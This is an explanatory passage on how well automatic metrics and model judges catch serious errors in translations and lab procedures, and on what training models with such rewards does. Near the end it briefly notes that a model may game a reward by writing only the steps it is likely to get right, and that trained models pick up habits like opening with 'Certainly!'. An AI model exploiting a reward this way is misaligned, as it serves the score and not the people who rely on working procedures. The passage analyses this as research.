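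Judges may also do worse on new materials. Accuracy was 78% on the four known materials and 62% on the three that nobody had reported making, but with only seven materials the difference could be chance (p = 0.11). The new materials also depended less on heat, so their novelty may not have been the cause. The model's choice changed with the order of the recipes in about 11% of pairs for the new materials and 5% for the known ones. Across all eight, it tended to be least consistent where it was least accurate. A laboratory can check for such reversals as a sign of trouble before it has any results of its own.

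Van Tilborg and colleagues didn't test overlap metrics, so the experiment can't show whether BLEU would have done worse than 72%. An overlap metric couldn't have given a score for the three new materials, because there was no published recipe to compare with.

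## Whether a score registers one serious error, and what training on it does

A metric can correlate well with expert grades even if it misses every fatal mistake, as long as very few procedures contain one, because the correlation depends on every procedure in the sample. To test whether a metric registers a serious error, researchers put one into a good text and measure how far the score falls. Translation researchers have done much more of this testing than researchers who work on procedures.

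### One wrong word in a translation

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, changed words in 100 restaurant reviews and scored each altered review against the original. A critical error reversed the opinion, as when "horrible" staff became "nice" staff. A non-critical error changed a different word and left the opinion alone. The average scores for the two kinds of error differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on any of the three metrics. One review said that a restaurant's pizza was the best "if you like thin crusted pizza":

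| Change | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Layer" instead of "crusted" | 76 | 50 | 90 |
| "Worst" instead of "best" | 73 | 50 | 86 |

Both errors lower the scores from 100, but the scores hardly show which one is serious. Not all of the non-critical errors were harmless. In one, staff who had been horrible "to us" became horrible "to him", which is also wrong but less serious.

Reviews with a reversed opinion still had an average BERTScore of 85. Saadany and Orăsan attribute this to the similar vectors of opposites.

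With real tweets, the scores could rank a bad translation above a good one. A translation that turned a tweet about happiness into one about anger had a BERTScore of 89. Another translation, which kept the feeling of the original but began with "My love is" instead of "Sweetie", scored 52.

Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, collected about 800 serious mistranslations of Arabic tweets about mental health. In one, "I have anxiety" became "I feel tight". The average BERTScore was 91 and the average BLEU score 30. The 91 is less alarming than it looks, since the rescaled BERTScore is 51. The study also gives no average for correct translations of similar tweets. Stronger evidence is that, on most metrics, scores were highest for the types of error that changed very little text, such as a missing word, a wrong preposition or a misread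 negation.

The largest of these tests is *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022), with 31,000 examples of 35 kinds of change. The researchers took decent machine translations into English, made one change to each, and counted how often a metric gave the altered version a lower score. Critical errors included negations, opposites, wrong numbers and missing subjects, while minor ones included spelling mistakes and missing punctuation:

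| Metric | Lower score after a critical error | Lower score after a minor error |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| BLEU | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| METEOR | 83.0% | 59.0% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| BLEURT-20, trained on human ratings | 98.8% | 98.0% |

BLEU failed on a fifth of the critical errors, probably because the reference was a separate human translation. If the original word didn't match the reference, replacing it with a wrong word removed no matches and left the score unchanged, which Karpinska and colleagues counted as a failure. The same can happen with procedures. If a model writes NEt3 where the reference has triethylamine, it has already lost the points for that word, so writing the wrong base instead would not lower its BLEU score any further.

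A metric that nearly always gives the faulty version a lower score may still lower it very little. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also compared each drop with the drop for an empty text:

$$z = \frac{\text{score of good translation} - \text{score of altered translation}}{\text{score of good translation} - \text{score of empty text}}$$

For BERTScore, z was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for writing the whole sentence in lower case. The harmless change in capitalization therefore lowered the score more than seven times as much as an error that could be a wrong temperature or dose.

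### Whether newer metrics do better

Training can make a metric much more sensitive to one kind of error. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, built a dataset of about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. They used it, along with human ratings of translations, to train a small version of BLEURT, which they called NegBLEURT. On the DEMETR examples, z changed as follows:

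| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Opposite word | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |

The new metric penalizes a negation almost as much as an empty text, but a wrong number still lowers the score very little. The low value for shuffled words probably comes from the small model Anschütz and colleagues started with, which was already insensitive to swapped words. A metric that barely reacts to word order would be a poor choice for procedures.

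A more recent test covers newer metrics and a language model as judge. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, made 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by one error and 334 that differed by an acceptable variation. MetricX-24 is a neural network trained on human ratings, and GEMBA asks a GPT model to rate the translation. The researchers standardised the drops within each metric, so a positive number below is a larger drop than that metric's average, and a negative number is a smaller one:

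| Change | BLEU | MetricX-24, reference only | GEMBA, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word ("pigeon" for "crow") | −0.27 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| Wrong pronoun | +0.06 | +1.15 | +0.34 |
| Missing subject | −0.21 | +0.39 | +0.02 |
| Wrong title ("king" for "duke") | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| Wrong tense | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| Harmless: space removed from a name | +0.50 | −0.18 | −0.56 |
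| Harmless: sentences divided differently | −0.23 | −0.44 | −0.74 |

Quinjica and colleagues interpret a negative value for an error as a sign that the metric scored the faulty translation higher. That goes too far, because a negative value can also mean that the score fell by less than average. Comparing the rows within a column is safer. BLEU scores fell more for a missing space in a name than for any of the five errors. MetricX-24 and GEMBA scores both fell more for every error than for the harmless changes, although the margin for a wrong tense was small. Quinjica and colleagues found MetricX-24 the most sensitive overall and concluded that no metric was reliable for every type of error. GEMBA was only weakly sensitive to missing subjects, which matters for procedures because a missing substance or step can be fatal.

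Units matter far more in a recipe than tenses or titles do. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) cites a study by Avramidis and Macketanz in which strong metrics could still perform poorly on measurement units and technical terms. Some researchers already use separate methods for overall quality and specific errors. For example, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses automatic metrics for the overall quality of translations and a model judge to check whether a negation has been preserved.

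### Checking a protocol step by step

A checker that assesses each step separately avoids averaging over the whole text. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check biology protocols this way. BioPRM takes the request and the complete protocol as input, without a reference, and estimates how likely each step is to be wrong. It also classifies the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol, so one bad step can be enough to fail it.

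The four types of error are easy to illustrate from cooking. F1 combines the share of errors that BioPRM finds with the share of its reports that are right:

| Type | What is wrong | Cooking example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation doesn't suit the task | Freezing bread dough to make it rise | 84.6 |
| Object | The material doesn't suit the operation | Whisking flour into stiff peaks | 71.9 |
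| Parameter | A value or unit is wrong | Boiling an egg for 6 hours | 66.1 |
| State | The step needs something that isn't available | Folding in whipped cream that nobody has whipped | 60.0 |

BioPRM found and correctly labelled only 49% of the state errors. These include missing preparations and steps in the wrong order, which a reader can't spot by looking at a single step.

The protocols came from SciRecipe, the dataset behind Thoth, and from two websites where scientists share methods. Language models added the errors. Two reviewers with biological expertise checked each protocol from the websites, but the labels for the altered SciRecipe protocols depend on language models and automatic checks.

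The test set has 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 are faulty. A checker that called every step correct would be right about the other 10,359, so its accuracy would be 88.5% without finding a single error. The table shows why accuracy is a bad measure here:

| Checker | Step accuracy | Faulty steps found | Reported errors that are real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 88.5% | 0% | – | 0 |
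| Claude-sonnet-5 | 86.1% | 55.6% | 35.7% | 43.5 |
| GPT-6-luna | 88.3% | 56.6% | 41.3% | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 92.8% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 57.7 |
| BioPRM | 95.2% | 70.3% | 85.0% | 76.9 |

GPT-6-luna found more than half the errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than that of a checker that flags nothing, because it also flagged many correct steps. BioPRM found about 943 of the 1,342 faulty steps and wrongly flagged about 167 correct ones.

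BioPRM's lead over the general models is hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues state that every model had the same test set, but the published rates for the three general models imply that about 43% of the protocols they checked were faulty, compared with 49% in the full set, so these models probably checked only part of it. BioPRM had also trained on 22,423 protocols, about half of which contained errors made in the same way as those in the test set, so it may have learned to recognise how language models write errors as well as what makes a protocol fail. The protocols have at most seven steps and the errors are artificial. Shao and colleagues leave longer procedures and natural errors to future work.

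BioPRM would also be less useful where errors are rarer. It flags 79.6% of faulty protocols and 9.4% of correct ones. In the test set, where about half the protocols are faulty, 89% of those it flags are faulty. If only one protocol in ten were faulty, it would flag about 80 faulty protocols and 84 correct ones in a batch of 1,000. A scientist would have to check all 164, and about 20 faulty protocols would still be missed.

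### Points and gates

Scoring with a rubric can still average out a serious error. QFANG's rubric gives safety 10 of its 100 points. A procedure that loses all 10 but is otherwise perfect scores 90, about the same as the 90.5 that GPT-5 gave to references with harmless changes. The total therefore reflects a dangerous error only if the judge also takes off points in other categories. GPT-5 did so when the wrong reagent was nonsensical, but there is no such result for a plausible wrong reagent.

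A pass-or-fail gate works differently because good marks elsewhere cannot offset a failure. The gate also becomes harder to pass as procedures get longer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, its average score stays at 95 for any length, but the share of its procedures with no errors falls from about 60% at ten steps to about 21% at thirty.

Jiang and colleagues used both methods on the robot code in their ProtoPilot study. They gave each program a quality score and separately required it to pass three checks, on its syntax, its parameters and its export to the robot's software:

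| System | Quality score | Passed all three checks | Biological safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 95.5 | 96.6% | 87.8 |
| LabScript-AI | 87.5 | 64.6% | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 17.7% | 58.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4 | 6.1% | 59.5 |
| Grok-4.3 | 83.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 77.1 | 12.6% | 66.3 |

GLM-5.1 scored one point higher than Grok-4.3 on quality, but its programs passed less than a fifth as often. General-purpose models passed up to 80% of the simplest tasks but no more than 21% of the hardest.

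These gates cover only what software can check with near certainty, such as whether a volume is possible. Biological safety is part of the score but is not a gate, so a program containing a biological hazard could pass all three gates. The gates in SCORE, Thoth's reward, have the same limitation.

A pass/fail test for safety would require a reliable way to recognise unsafe procedures. A laboratory that used BioPRM's verdict on the whole protocol this way would reject about one correct protocol in eleven and accept one faulty protocol in five. A score with the same error rates would at least leave the borderline cases to a person.

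### What a model learns from a small deduction

Weaknesses in a score matter more when researchers train a model on it, because the model then changes to suit the score. Thoth and the models in *BLEUBERI* both trained with a method called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward R with the rewards of the model's other answers to the same question:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

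A positive A makes the answer more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely. Suppose a model writes five versions of a recipe. Four are copies of the reference and each get a reward of 100, while the fifth has a fatal error but still gets 97. The faulty recipe then has an A of −2, so even a small deduction strongly discourages the error.

But sound recipes usually differ from the reference in harmless ways. If the four sound versions score 100, 90, 85 and 80, the average of all five is 90.4 and the faulty recipe's A is about +0.9. Training then makes the faulty recipe more likely and three of the sound ones less likely. Over many questions, the error would still lower the score on average, but the harmless differences would add a lot of noise.

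Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training a version of Thoth on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore instead of SCORE:

| Measure | Trained on SCORE | Trained on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Average BLEU | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| METEOR | 47.4 | 43.9 |
| Keyword match | 54.1 | 50.5 |
| Order agreement (Order-Tau) | 73.3 | 52.4 |
| Same number of steps | 53.0 | 44.5 |
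| Objects and parameters | 46.6 | 38.7 |

Each version did better on what its own reward measured. Sun and colleagues designed the last three measures, and SCORE rewards much the same things, so those rows favour the version trained on SCORE. But that version also did better on METEOR and keyword matching, which neither reward included. The comparison has one result for each version and no expert grades or laboratory tests, so it doesn't establish which version's protocols work better.

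The two columns compare two trained models, not one model before and after training, so they don't show that training on overlap damaged the order of the steps. Sun and colleagues report that training on SCORE raised their five measures of order, steps and content by 11.1 points on average, to 54.8. If both averages cover the same measures, the model started at about 43.7. The version trained on overlap averages 44.1. Training on overlap seems to have improved the wording and left the average for order, steps and content about the same.

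In another version, Sun and colleagues removed the part of the SCORE reward that compares the number of steps with the reference. The share of protocols with the right number of steps fell from 53% to 10%, and METEOR fell from 47.4 to 26.1. Average BLEU hardly moved, from 43.6 to 43.1, so a group monitoring only BLEU would have missed these large drops. They may have happened because SCORE averages details only over matched steps, which lets a model gain by writing only the steps it is likely to get right.

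### When training on BLEU works

Chang and colleagues had much better results with BLEU as the only reward. They trained three models on 5,000 general instructions, most of them writing tasks, and compared BLEU with a reward model of 8 billion parameters and with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. The averages over four tests of how well models follow instructions were:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on references | Trained on BLEU | Trained on the reward model |
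|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by only one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four, so the gains from BLEU depended on the references. A language model graded all four tests, so two of the researchers checked whether people would agree by comparing 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of the pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, and the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5%, so the comparison supports equal quality less strongly than it first appears to.

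Chang and colleagues also worried that a model might exploit BLEU by copying superficial phrases, but they found little sign of this. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model did better than the other two on two sets of questions and about as well as the reward-model version on a third. However, training with either reward can strengthen habits that the reward was not meant to encourage. The smaller Qwen model trained on BLEU began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which occurs in fewer than 1% of the references, and the version trained on the reward model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!".

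The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter or an explanation judges the whole answer, and a good reference contains many of the facts and much of the structure that the person wants. Sharing more of its wording therefore improves the answer. Thoth's protocols also came closer to the references' wording, but this barely improved the order or number of steps. Chang and colleagues did not test whether an answer still works when someone follows it exactly.

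When QFANG was trained on a step-based reward, GPT-5's grades for its procedures also rose, even though GPT-5's rubric was not part of the reward. This is some evidence that such training can improve more than the reward score. But QFANG's reward drops very little when a long procedure uses the wrong base, which is the same weakness shown by the recipe with the 3-point error.
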